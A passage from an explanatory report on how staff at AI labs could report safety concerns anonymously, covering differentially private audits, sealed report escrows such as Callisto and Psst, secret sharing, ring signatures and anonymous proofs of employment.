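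An auditor who always inspects the target with the most reports offers reporters almost no protection, because a single report decides the choice when nobody else has reported. The auditor could instead apply Warner's idea to the choice of target, following the reports with some probability and otherwise picking at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this can do little better than always picking at random.

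With five labs and a delta of 0.10, each lab has a 20% chance of an audit if there are no reports. One report may raise a lab's chance to 30% at most, so the auditor can follow the reports only one time in eight. But one report can put a lab in the lead just as a hundred can, so a lab with a hundred reports and no close rival would also have at most a 30% chance of an audit.

Richter and Kusner's own method adds noise to the counts instead. The auditor keeps a noisy count for each target and inspects the target with the highest one. A single report hardly affects the ranking, but a hundred will probably change it. The noise has to protect every decision in a long series, but the amount needed grows very slowly as the series gets longer, because a known mathematical technique lets the auditor reuse some of the noise from one period to the next.

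#### How many reports it takes

Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations. In one, a single target had a lead of up to 128 reports over the other targets, which numbered between 4 and 199. Their method made fewer mistakes as the lead grew, while the version based on randomised response barely improved. In another, where an auditor made 1,000 decisions about 50 targets, their method did nearly as well as always choosing the target with the most reports. They set the randomised-response auditor to pick at random more often than their proofs require, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the limit on its performance applies at any setting.

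The second simulation assumed about eleven new reports for every audit decision, but a lab with 2,000 staff might produce only two or three reports about AI safety in a year.

Richter and Kusner's figures show what this would mean for five labs. With delta at 0.10 and 100 periods since the last audits, the noise in each lab's count has a standard deviation of about 10 reports. If only one lab has any reports, its chance of being chosen is:

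| Reports about that lab | Chance that the auditor picks it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | About 22% |
| 10 | About 49% |
| 30 | More than 90% |

A lone reporter would be well hidden but have almost no influence. Collecting ten reports could take years. Raising delta to 0.20 would halve the noise, but even a single decision at 0.10 needs noise of about four reports. The method looks better suited to a regulator that handles all kinds of complaints about many companies than to one that handles only complaints about frontier AI.

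#### What the guarantee leaves out

The auditor must be trustworthy because it sees the real reports. Protection also weakens when one person reports repeatedly. After three reports, the lab that began at even odds could be right about that person up to 65% of the time. Richter and Kusner could not get data from any real auditor to test the method.

They also warn that the guarantee doesn't cover leaked access logs, suspicions the employer already holds, or audits with too narrow a scope. Even if an auditor picks a lab by a perfectly private method, asking for a single test result that only twelve people had read would suggest that one of them raised the concern. To keep the protection, the auditor would have to ask every lab it visits for the same broad set of records.

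The auditor must also carry out regular audits for reasons other than reports. If a regulator can staff only one AI audit a year, or has no legal power to inspect a lab without cause, it has no routine audits for a reporter to hide among.

### Why text and documents are different

Each of these methods works because the same result could easily have occurred without the reporter. An employee with no concerns can answer "yes", and a lab can get an audit even if nobody there has reported anything. But a paragraph explaining which result the managers left out of a safety summary, and how they justified it, would almost never appear by chance, so these methods would do little to hide that someone had reported it.

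To make such a paragraph differentially private, the system would have to produce similar paragraphs fairly often when nobody had reported anything. It would invent detailed accusations against real managers, and the recipient couldn't tell these from the true ones. Changing random words in a real report doesn't help much either, because changes heavy enough to hide the facts that point to the twelve readers would also make the report useless.

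A long questionnaire runs into the same difficulty. Suppose it breaks the report into 20 yes-or-no questions and randomises each answer with p at 0.75. In the worst case, the answers together could multiply the odds against someone by 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. To keep the total epsilon at 1.1, each answer could be true only 51.4% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

A stolen or copied document is even harder to protect, because its value as evidence depends on it being unaltered. If the software changed the figures in a test report, the lab could truthfully call the report a forgery. But the lab could compare an unchanged report with its access logs and marked copies to look for the person who leaked it.

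Randomised surveys therefore suit a few fixed questions that the lab asks everyone. The choice of question can itself expose someone. If a new question suddenly appears about whether managers have left results out of safety summaries, the managers will wonder who suggested it. A board could avoid this by choosing the questions a year ahead and asking all of them every time. If the number of worried staff then rose sharply, the board could order a broad review and obtain the test records from the lab's own systems, so no employee would have to copy them.

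## Can reports stay sealed until others match them?

A board can learn from a survey that about 30 staff are worried, but it still needs someone to explain what went wrong. The people who could explain may each be waiting for somebody else to speak first. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who leaked more than 100,000 of the company's records, told GIJN that he held back for months, hoping a colleague would come forward first.

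The first person to report faces the employer alone and is the easiest to disbelieve. Ayres and Unkovic, in *Information Escrows*, call this the first-mover disadvantage. They propose an information escrow, which holds a report sealed until a stated condition is met. A victim of harassment, for example, could lodge a complaint with instructions to forward it only if someone else complains about the same person.

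Suppose three of the twelve people who read the missing test result believe that managers hid it, and each would report if one other person did. All three stay silent because none of them will go first. An escrow would let each of them deposit a sealed report, and the first report would be opened when a second person deposited one.

But the escrow's operator then holds a list of accusers that the employer would want to see. A single trusted person could read a report early, lose it, or hand it over under pressure. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to keep a report unreadable, even to the people who store it, until others match it.

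### Two points on a line

Most of these designs use secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that only a set number of them together reveal it. Take the secret 7, choose a random number, say 5, and use them to define a line:

y = 7 + 5x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. When x is 1, y is 12, which leaves 1, so one person gets the point (1, 1). When x is 2, y is 17, which leaves 6, so another person gets (2, 6).

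Someone who has only the point (1, 1) knows that the secret and the slope add up to 1, modulo 11. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 5, 3 with a slope of 9, or 0 with a slope of 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the point reveals nothing about the secret.

Anyone with both points can easily find the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 2, y rises from 1 to 6, so the slope is 5. One step back from the first point, at x = 0, y is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

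Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number, so nobody can guess the secret by trying every value. To require three people instead of two, they replace the line with a parabola, since two points don't determine a parabola.

### How Callisto opens a pair of reports

Callisto is an American nonprofit that helps victims of sexual assault, originally on university campuses, find out whether the same person has assaulted someone else. Most of the more than 200 student survivors it surveyed thought that reporting was not worth it unless they knew they weren't the only victim. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a design that calculates a line from the identity of the accused person, so that two strangers who accuse the same person get points on the same line without either knowing that the other exists.

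1. The user enters something that identifies the accused, such as an email address, phone number or social media page. The user's browser disguises this and sends it to a key server, which combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The browser removes the disguise and is left with a long, random-looking number. The server can't read the identifier, but the same identifier always produces the same number.
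2. From that number, the browser calculates a matching label and the slope and secret of a line. Anyone who names the same person gets the same label and the same line.
3. The browser uses the user's account to choose a point on the line. Someone who reports the same person twice gets the same point both times, so the second report adds nothing.
4. The browser encrypts the report so that opening it requires the line's secret. It also encrypts the point so that only Callisto's outside lawyers can read it.
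5. The database compares labels. When two agree, the lawyers decrypt the two points, work out the line and open both reports.

Each user then gets a lawyer, who contacts them separately and explains their options. Callisto's own staff never hold a key that opens the reports, so a court order served on Callisto would produce only scrambled data. A court could also seek information from the lawyers, but Callisto expects attorney-client privilege, which protects conversations with one's lawyer, to cover what they hold.

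There is some evidence that people use such a system. An earlier version, which required users to trust Callisto instead of relying on this cryptography, ran at 13 universities. According to figures cited in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018), survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. But people who look up a reporting website are probably closer to reporting already, so the comparison exaggerates the escrow's effect.

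Universities were reluctant to adopt the system, and since October 2023 Callisto has offered it directly to anyone with an American university email address. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, who described the new service in 2026, say the universities were worried about their reputations. An AI lab might be reluctant for the same reason, so an escrow for lab staff should probably not need the lab's permission.

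### Who has to be trusted

In *Cryptography for #MeToo*, Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019) found three weaknesses in Callisto's design. A dishonest user could open somebody else's report by submitting one under an invented identity or another real user's identity. A user working with whoever runs the database could look up a name and count the reports against it. The key server's operator could see when each user made a report, because users have to log in to the server.

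Their own system, WhoToo, imitates a clerk who receives sealed envelopes with the accused's name on the outside and the accuser's inside. The clerk sorts the envelopes into piles by the name of the accused and opens a pile only when it contains, say, three. In WhoToo, a group of servers does this job on encrypted names. No server can read a name, and as long as no more than a set number of servers are corrupt, anyone watching can see only the total number of accusations in the system.

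WhoToo users register with proof of their identity and then sign each accusation with a group signature, which proves that a registered user signed it without showing which one. If three accusations match, a large enough group of servers can work together to trace the signatures to names. A false accuser therefore risks exposure, and nobody can sign as someone else.

Arun and colleagues' system, Secure Allegation Escrows, also divides the work among several organisations, and no minority of them can learn anything about a sealed report. The main difference is that users choose their own thresholds. Suppose three people report the same thing and want at least two, three and five reports respectively, counting their own. Nothing opens, because three reports are too few for the third person, the remaining two are too few for the second, and the first can't be matched alone. If a fourth person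 reports with a threshold of three, that report opens together with the first two, and the one with a threshold of five stays sealed.

Arun and colleagues think this flexibility matters most when people accuse their employer, because one or two allies may be little better than none. They suggest a threshold of 50 or more might suit such cases.

They also address clues from timing. An employee who registers with an escrow the week after a disputed test will look suspicious, so they suggest that a company enrol all its staff when it hires them. Users connect through Tor, and the organisations running the escrow file meaningless reports at random times to disguise the real ones.

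Rajan and colleagues defend Callisto's simpler arrangement. They argue that people find it hard to trust a collection of organisations because it is unclear who is to blame if something goes wrong. They also think that registering with an authority creates a list of likely users, and that it is unreasonable to ask a distressed person to choose a threshold.

The last objection is weaker for an engineer with a safety concern, who can probably judge how many allies would be enough. The objection to registration is stronger, because if only worried staff enrolled, the list of members would be nearly as useful to the lab as the reports. An AI lab could remove the suspicion attached to joining by enrolling every employee, but few labs have an obvious reason to do so.

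### Adding up answers that nobody can read

The servers in WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The same technique can replace the trusted counter in a staff survey, who would otherwise hold everyone's true answers.

*Prio* (2017) describes a practical system for adding up people's answers without revealing any one person's answer. In its simplest form, each person splits their answer into random-looking pieces, one for each server. Suppose three employees answer a yes-or-no question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and two servers do arithmetic modulo 11.

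| Employee | Answer | Piece sent to server A | Piece sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Each employee picks the first piece at random and chooses the second so that the two add up to the answer modulo 11. Each server therefore holds only random numbers, and it adds up its column and publishes the total. The two totals, 10 and 3, make 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so two people said "yes". The modulus has to be larger than the number of people, so a survey of 200 staff could use 211.

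An employee could cheat in this simple version by splitting the number 50 instead of 1. Much of *Prio* is about how the servers can check that each answer is valid while it stays hidden from them.

Boston employers have used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted figures for the whole city, but companies did not want to show their payrolls to anyone. Software from Boston University added a random number to each company's figures. A university server added up the disguised figures, the council added up the random numbers, and subtracting the second total from the first gave the true total. The companies had volunteered and had no reason to fear punishment for their answers, so the survey is stronger evidence that the arithmetic works than that frightened people would trust the method.

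An exact total would still reveal a person's answer to anyone who already knew their colleagues' answers, so each server can add noise before publishing. At the epsilon of 1.1 used earlier for a trusted counter, each server's noise would have a standard deviation of 1.3 people. Server A could subtract its noise from the published figure but not server B's, so the answers stay protected even from the people running the servers.

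Adding two lots of noise raises the typical error from 1.3 people to 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8, which is still far below the error of 12 people in a randomised survey of 200 staff. The staff's privacy depends on the two servers belonging to organisations that won't cooperate against them, because together the servers could reconstruct every answer. A university and a nonprofit might qualify, but two departments of the same lab would not.

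### What would two lab reports have in common?

Callisto can match reports automatically because two victims of the same person can both give that person's phone number. Safety concerns have no such identifier. One engineer might describe the missing test result as "a misleading safety summary" while a colleague calls it "the cyberattack test we dropped", so software looking for identical labels would never connect the two reports.

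Both reporters would need to choose from the same list. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes matching reports by company and type of issue, and gives "AI safety" as an example of a type. That is too broad for a company whose main controversies are about AI safety. A report about the missing test result could match one about a researcher's workload, and both would open for no good reason. Arun and colleagues warn against ambiguous labels because a false match exposes people who were promised secrecy.

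A narrower label could combine a model's name with a dated incident, a named test, or a numbered promise in the lab's published safety policy. The engineer who sees a broken promise and the colleague who sees a dropped test might still pick different labels. Callisto partly solves this by letting users enter several identifiers for the accused and treating two reports as a match if any one of them agrees. Lab staff could likewise enter the model, the test and the promise separately, though a match on the model alone would again be too broad.

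Unreleased models also complicate matching. The escrow can't list a secret code name in a public menu, and an insider who suggested adding it would be leaking it. Staff could type in the code name, since the system only compares disguised versions, but they would all have to spell it the same way for their reports to match.

### Guessing a label and baiting a match

Labels are easy to guess when there are few possible ones. Five labs with 20 models each and 30 types of concern would give only 3,000 labels, while a ten-digit phone number has up to ten billion possible values. A thief who stole the key server's secret key and a copy of the database could calculate all 3,000 labels on a laptop and work out what every sealed report was about. The thief still couldn't read the reports without the lawyers' keys.

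Callisto splits the secret key between two servers run by different administrators and limits how many identifiers a user can look up. The limit would slow down someone trying all 3,000 labels, but it would do little to stop a lab manager who cared only about the missing test result and needed a single guess. If the manager also had access to the database, seeing one matching report would be enough to start a search among the twelve readers. WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows protect better against guessing, because nobody can test a guess without the help of several servers.

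A manager could also file a report as bait. Kuykendall and colleagues give the example of a system that opens reports only when three accuse the same person. Bob wants to know whether anyone has accused him, so he accuses himself twice under false identities. If someone contacts him about a match, he knows there was a genuine report. Registration stops him from inventing identities, but he can still ask two friends to accuse him.

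According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own social media details into Callisto, so the lawyers check each report before doing anything else. Callisto also refuses attachments because people have uploaded terabytes of data to run up its costs.

Both WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows rely on the threat of exposure to discourage bait, since a match also reveals the false accuser's name. But someone could file bait with a threshold of 1,000, so that it never opened, and have a corrupt member of the escrow check what it matched. Secure Allegation Escrows closes this loophole by comparing two reports only when both are waiting for the same number of further matches, so the bait is as likely to open as the report it finds.

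The threat of exposure may be a weaker deterrent in a lab. A false accusation of assault can ruin the accuser, but an employee who files a safety concern at a manager's request can say they were worried. If they had read the test report, their account would be accurate, and a lawyer would have little reason to doubt it. The lawyer's best protection is to question each person separately and say nothing about a match until both accounts have held up.

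### Two reporters among twelve readers

A higher threshold makes baiting harder, but it also makes genuine matches rarer. Suppose each of the twelve readers independently has a 10% chance of making a deposit.

| Reports needed | Chance that enough people report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

With a threshold of two, there is a 38% chance that exactly one person reports and the report stays sealed. A group of twelve could never reach the threshold of 50 that Arun and colleagues suggest. If 200 people knew about the problem and were just as willing to report, they would almost certainly meet even a threshold of five.

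In reality, colleagues don't decide independently. A dismissal like those at OpenAI could silence all twelve at once. They may also report to different places. If two of them each picked one of three escrows at random, they would have only a one-in-three chance of a match. Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) describes a similar problem at Meta, where three insiders each held part of a story about how the company was moderating posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out.

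A match doesn't hide the reporters among more people. If the lab learns that two of the twelve readers reported rather than one, the initial probability that any given reader is a reporter doubles from one in twelve to one in six. The combined reports may also contain more identifying detail than either did alone. The two reporters do gain credibility and are no longer alone, and the employer may find it harder to fire two people for the same complaint without attracting attention.

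The reporters may also identify each other. If only two people attended the meeting where managers dropped the test, each will know who the other reporter is as soon as a lawyer mentions a match. One could then tell the lab, perhaps hoping for lenient treatment.

Waiting for a match is dangerous when the harm could come quickly. If one engineer notices that someone is copying a model's weights to an outside server, a second witness may not appear until the weights are gone. Slower problems may also have only one witness, just as most of the harassment victims in the Bangladeshi garment factories were the only victim on their team. An escrow could let reporters set a date for their report to open even without a match, but anyone who did so would have to be prepared to be the only reporter.

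### What Psst's lawyers do by hand

Psst, the nonprofit that Jennifer Gibson co-founded, runs the closest existing thing to an escrow for AI lab staff, a digital safe that it opened to technology and government workers in January 2025. Users describe the problem and tag it with the organisation, department and type of concern. They can then keep the deposit sealed unless it matches another, send it to the lawyers immediately, or store it privately with a date stamp. The date stamp could later help show that the engineer had raised the missing test result before a dispute with managers began.

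As of December 2025, Psst told users that its lawyers looked through the tags themselves, so the matching involved no cryptography. If two deposits seemed to match, a lawyer decrypted both to check and then contacted each depositor. The lawyers promise not to reveal one depositor to another, and nothing goes further without the depositors' consent.

Encryption protects the deposits from outsiders, but a Psst lawyer has access to the key. The lawyer promises not to open a lone deposit but could do so, whereas Callisto's design prevents a lawyer from decrypting a report until another matches it. TIME points out that an opponent could sue to try to get the key. Legal privilege should help Psst resist, but it wouldn't protect the key from a foreign intelligence service. The tags alone could also help identify a reporter, since "safety testing" at a small lab may describe fewer than a dozen people.

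| System | What reports must share | Reports needed | Who could open a lone report early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callisto (2018 design) | An identifier of the accused | Two | A lawyer who obtained the database and correctly guessed who was accused |
| WhoToo | The name of the accused | A fixed number, such as three | More than a set number of corrupt servers |
| Secure Allegation Escrows | Identical menu choices | Each reporter chooses | A majority of the organisations running it |
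| Psst's safe | Similar tags, as judged by a lawyer | Two | A Psst lawyer with the key |

Relying on lawyers has advantages for AI safety reports. A lawyer can see that "a misleading safety summary" and "the cyberattack test we dropped" may refer to the same problem, which a system comparing labels can't do. A lawyer can also notice that a deposit looks like bait, or call a depositor whose concern seems too urgent to wait.

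Gibson wants to automate the matching so that nobody at Psst reads a deposit before it has a match. In early 2025 she sketched a version in which a closed language model would compare the deposits. The model could match deposits that were worded differently, but it would have to process their readable text, so users would need to trust the computer it ran on.

Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab took a different approach in a prototype they built for Psst. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the reporter's device encrypts the report for the recipient, splits it into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough reports concern the same company and issue, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports. If the organisations conspired to combine their fragments early, they would get only the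 encrypted report. The prototype can also require reporters to prove that they work at the company before it accepts their reports.

Trapp and colleagues also tried running the matching inside a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect. Users can check remotely which program is running there, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips.

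Psst's *Safe* page describes encrypted matching across deposits as a feature of upcoming versions. For now, an engineer who makes a deposit relies mainly on Psst's lawyers.

Few people have tested the matching so far. GIJN reports that 55 employees used the safe in its first year and that Psst had found at least one match. Most people who contacted Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. One was Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who later sued its owner, Meta, for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Psst helped him find an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him.

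AIWI notes that Psst does not take classified information or large collections of documents. The engineer could describe the missing test result in the safe but couldn't upload the lab's whole test archive. If the model was due for release within days, the engineer should ask for a lawyer at once, though even that might be too slow because Psst aims to reply within three business days.

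## How can a recipient believe someone who gives no name?

A lawyer, journalist or regulator who receives an unsigned report about the missing test result has to work out whether the sender has ever worked at the lab. "The lab hid a bad safety test" is fairly safe to send because any of the lab's 2,000 staff could have written it, but an outsider could have written it too. "The lab dropped Monday's cyberattack test after the model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts" is easier to believe and to check, but it puts the sender at more risk because only the twelve people who read the test report knew those details.

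The recipient can ease this conflict by checking the sender and the claim separately. Proof that the sender works at the lab needn't narrow the list of possible senders much, because 2,000 people could supply it. The recipient can then test the claim against evidence that doesn't come from the sender.

### A fake badge and an 18-page report

Detail alone has become weak evidence. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, supposedly an engineer at a food delivery company, wrote that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from the most desperate. The post got 86,000 upvotes. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, a journalist asked the user for proof and received a photo of an Uber Eats badge with the name hidden, then an 18-page technical report marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas.

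The report fooled the journalist at first. But it supported every accusation in the post, including some that a technical paper would not normally cover, and the user would not suggest any colleagues to talk to. Google's Gemini model detected a hidden watermark in the badge, showing that Google's AI had made or edited it. A former engineer at a ridesharing company then found mistakes in the report. When the journalist asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye.

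A few years ago the report's length would have made it more believable, because few people would have put that much work into a prank. An AI model can now write a report that long in minutes. The watermark check catches only images from tools that add a watermark, so a more careful hoaxer could have avoided it.

Some of the warning signs would also fit a genuine source. A frightened engineer might refuse to name colleagues. *Platformer*'s journalist noticed errors in the user's chat messages but none in the original post, but an engineer who used AI to disguise their writing style in the post would leave the same mismatch.

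### Testing the claim without exposing the source

A two-way mailbox lets the recipient ask the reporter questions. In its 2008 guidance to the public, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised to give concerns raised anonymously the same type of review as those from named people, but it preferred to have contact details in case it needed more information.

The safest questions are ones that hundreds of insiders can answer and outsiders can't, such as what staff call the system for booking test machines. A former employee can confirm the answer without hearing the accusation. If the recipient instead asked whether the engineer attended the meeting where managers dropped the test, the answer would reveal far more about the engineer and prove less, because the recipient couldn't check it.

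The recipient can also look for public evidence of the problem. If the lab's last three safety summaries each included a cyberattack test and the new one doesn't, the recipient can ask about the gap, since any reader could have noticed it. Showing the leaked document to someone for an opinion is riskier. *The Intercept*'s reporter did this with Reality Winner's document, and the contractor who saw it told the government.

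A regulator can ask the company for the evidence without explaining why. NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) explains how to do this at companies the agency licenses. Inspectors may test an allegation during a routine inspection, and must not tell the company unless the agency's review board instructs them to. They start near the alleged problem, but not so near that they seem to be looking for it, and examine the whole area of work around it. They interview as many relevant staff as possible, one at a time if they can, and collect documents that support or disprove the allegation. They may interview the person who reported it only if a routine inspection would have included that person.

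An AI regulator could likewise ask a lab for a list of every safety test it ran on its last three models. If the list left out the test the engineer described, the regulator could compare the list with records of computer use for the same weeks. If the list included the test, the regulator could ask why the summary left it out. Either way, the regulator would base its next question on the lab's own records.

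The NRC's guidance warns that unusual attention to one area can still make a company suspect an allegation. If the company asks, inspectors reply that they can't discuss whether there was one. This protects the reporter only if inspectors give the same reply when there was no allegation. A journalist can't demand records, and has to rely more on proof that the source is an insider.

### How a ring signature works

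An ordinary digital signature would expose the reporter because it proves who signed the report. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) imagines a cabinet minister who wants to convince a journalist that a leak came from the cabinet without revealing which minister sent it. The paper's solution is the ring signature, which proves that a member of a named group signed without showing which member.

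Each member of the group has a private key and has published a public key. The signer uses their own private key and the other members' public keys, so the other members don't have to agree to the signature or even know about it.

Here, anyone can use a public key to turn one number into another, but only the holder of the matching private key can reverse the conversion. Suppose the engineer forms a ring with two colleagues, Alice and Ben, and the software does arithmetic modulo 11.

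1. The software calculates a target from the text of the report, say 4. A changed word would almost always give a different target in a real system, where the numbers are hundreds of digits long.
2. It picks random numbers for Alice and Ben, say 5 and 2. Their public keys convert these to 4 and 7, which add up to 11, or 0 modulo 11.
3. To reach the target, the engineer's converted number must therefore be 4. The software uses the engineer's private key to work backwards from 4 and gets 3.
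4. The engineer sends the report, the three public keys and the numbers 5, 2 and 3.

The journalist converts the three numbers with the public keys and gets 4, 7 and 4. They add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11, so the signature is valid. The journalist knows that somebody used one of the three private keys, because nobody could have done step 3 without one.

But Alice could have sent the same numbers by choosing 2 and 3 at random and working backwards to 5. In this example, 121 sets of three numbers reach the target, and each member would be equally likely to produce any of them. More computing power can't help an investigator, because the numbers contain no information about who signed. Someone who broke the keys years later could forge new signatures but still couldn't tell who made this one.

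The real design replaces the addition with a chain of encryption steps that must end on the number it started from. Rivest and colleagues rejected simple addition because a forger with enough public keys could find numbers that add up without any private key.

Another version lets the signer claim authorship later. The software generates the other members' numbers from a secret starting value, which the signer can publish when it is safe. If the lab found that value on the engineer's laptop first, it could also prove that the engineer signed.

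The engineer still has to choose the ring. A ring of the twelve readers would prove that the author had read the test report, but would also give the newspaper the lab's list of suspects. A ring of 200 staff would hide the engineer better from the newspaper but prove less. Either way, the other members might be angry to find their names on an accusation they had never seen, and none of them could prove they hadn't signed it. The engineer would also have to send the message through something like Tor, since the signature doesn't hide where it came from.

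The main obstacle is that lab staff would need public keys that outsiders know to be theirs. According to *Today's ring signatures and related tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the only real use of ring signatures so far is in Monero, a cryptocurrency. The post includes a suggestion to use keys from Nostr, a social network whose users hold their own, but according to the post, not many OpenAI or Anthropic employees will probably join. It also includes a warning that the ring-signature tool for Nostr has not had a formal security audit. A lab could solve the problem by accident if it gave every engineer a suitable key for signing code and published the public keys.

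### Credentials issued by the employer

An anonymous credential is a signed digital certificate that lets its holder prove a fact without giving a name. The lab would issue one to each employee, whose software would generate a new proof from it each time they used it. Even if the lab and a newspaper that received the proof compared records, they couldn't link the proof to the certificate it came from. A credential can also contain several facts, of which the holder can reveal only one. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives the example of a driving licence, which records the holder's age, home state and the vehicles they can drive. A lab employee could prove that they worked in model testing without revealing their team.

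The employer has to issue the credential, though. Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar point out in *YouChoose* that an employee who asked for a privacy tool would arouse suspicion, and that the employer might refuse. The lab could avoid singling anyone out by giving every new employee a credential for staff surveys, but a lab that feared leaks would have little reason to do so.

Wechta and colleagues propose a system for the EU's whistleblowing rules in which people entitled to report enrol first, then report in a separate step under pseudonyms tied to them. The system also allows "controlled identity disclosure", so reporters have to trust whoever controls it.

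### Proving that you have a company email account

Most lab staff have a company email account, and several tools use it to prove employment without the employer's help. The usual check, in which a website emails a code to the work address, would give the website the reporter's address and could let the employer see the email.

In *YouChoose*, the employee connects to the company's mail server through the recipient's computer, over an encrypted connection that the recipient can't read. In its simplest form, the employee sends two emails to an account they can check, and the recipient tosses a coin to decide which one to let through. The employee then says which one arrived. Someone without a company account would have to guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right once and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Varshney and colleagues found a way to get the same certainty from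 a single email, with a delay of about one second.

The method assumes that the employer can't see the traffic between the employee and the recipient, and doesn't recognise the recipient's network address. A lab that allows email only on its own monitored laptops would probably defeat it.

Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built three other methods for Psst. One method uses email signatures, which Trapp explains company mail servers add to each outgoing message to help other servers detect forgeries. The tool generates a random shopping list, which the employee sends from work to a personal address and then uploads. The list shows that the employee wrote the email rather than received it from a colleague. But the upload seems to include the employee's address, so the employee has to trust the server that checks it. If the tool became popular, a lab could also search its outgoing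 mail for odd shopping lists.

The second method works for people whose work email address LinkedIn has already verified. A browser extension hides the person's name while proving that LinkedIn displayed the verification. Former employees can use this method if they verified the address before leaving.

The third checks whether the person is on the company's network and disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. It suits large companies with well-known network addresses, but visitors can use the office network too. It also requires reporters to take a risk at work, and monitoring software on a company laptop could record what they do despite the disguise.

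Other tools use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When someone signs in to a website with a Google account, Google sends the site a signed record of their name, email address and company domain. Aztec's *StealthNote* describes an app that proves Google signed such a record for an account at a given company, while hiding the name and email address. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a similar tool that puts the report's digital fingerprint in the sign-in record, so nobody can attach the proof to a different report.

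Google receives the fingerprint when the person signs in, so if it kept the record and later obtained the report, it could find out which account had made the proof. An employee of another lab might accept that risk, but a Google DeepMind employee would be giving the evidence to their employer.

| Method | What it needs from the employer | What the employer may notice | Can one person pose as several? |
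|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Staff with publicly known keys | Nothing, if the keys already exist | Yes, unless signatures carry a linking tag |
| Anonymous credential | A credential for each employee | Who asked for one, unless everyone gets one | Not if each person gets one with limited uses |
| *YouChoose* | Ordinary company email | A login from an unfamiliar address | Yes |
| Shopping-list email | Ordinary company email | A message to a personal address | Yes, unless the checker records addresses |
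| LinkedIn proof | A work address that LinkedIn has verified | Probably nothing | Yes, if the proof hides which account it came from |
| Google sign-in proof | Google accounts for staff | Possibly the sign-in | Yes, unless proofs carry a linking tag |
| Office network check | Well-known network addresses | A visit to an ordinary-looking site | Yes |

### Counting people without naming them

If one angry employee could pose as five, their complaints would look like a pattern and could open an escrow that waits for matching reports. Linkable ring signatures prevent this by adding a tag that is always the same for the same signer, so five different tags mean five different keys. In the usual designs, the software calculates the tag from the private key, so someone who seized the key could recalculate the tag and identify the signer. The tag also links all of one person's reports, and each report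 may add another clue to who they are.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies a credential that its holder can use only a fixed number of times, and nobody can connect one use to another. A regulator could use it to allow each employee one report per quarter without linking the reports. An employee who noticed two serious problems in the same quarter would have to put both in one report or wait.

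In practice, an organiser usually does the counting. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against letting the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, all from verified current employees and about half of them anonymous. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. Readers had to trust the organisers' count, and the anonymous signers had to trust the organisers with whatever proof of employment they had provided.

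Limits on numbers can't stop a manager from asking four friends to file false reports. Five honest people may also have heard the same mistaken rumour.

### Hiding a report in a conversation where everyone is named

Each message in a lab's internal chat carries its sender's name, so readers already know that everyone in the chat is an insider. Suppose the engineer could hide a report in an ordinary group chat so that anyone could extract it without being able to tell who had put it there. Readers would know that it came from someone in the chat, and the engineer wouldn't need a newspaper's server or Tor.

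In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022), Agrikola, Couteau and Maier studied whether someone can hide a message in a group chat without revealing who sent it, when the other people in the chat don't know about it and no outside party helps. They proved that no such system can both deliver the message almost every time and hide the sender almost perfectly. This holds however many other people take part and for any practical length of conversation, even if the message is a single "yes" or "no".

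The proof gives an investigator a way to find the sender. Suppose Alice and Ben chat for 100 rounds and one of them is hiding a "yes". The investigator replaces Ben's last message with random data and tries to extract the answer. The extraction becomes slightly less reliable if Ben was the sender, and works as well as before if he was chatting innocently. The investigator does the same with Alice's last message, compares the results, and works back through the earlier rounds. Once all the sender's messages have been replaced, the extraction is no better than a coin toss, so its reliability must have dropped at some point when the investigator replaced one of them, and the investigator can detect that drop.

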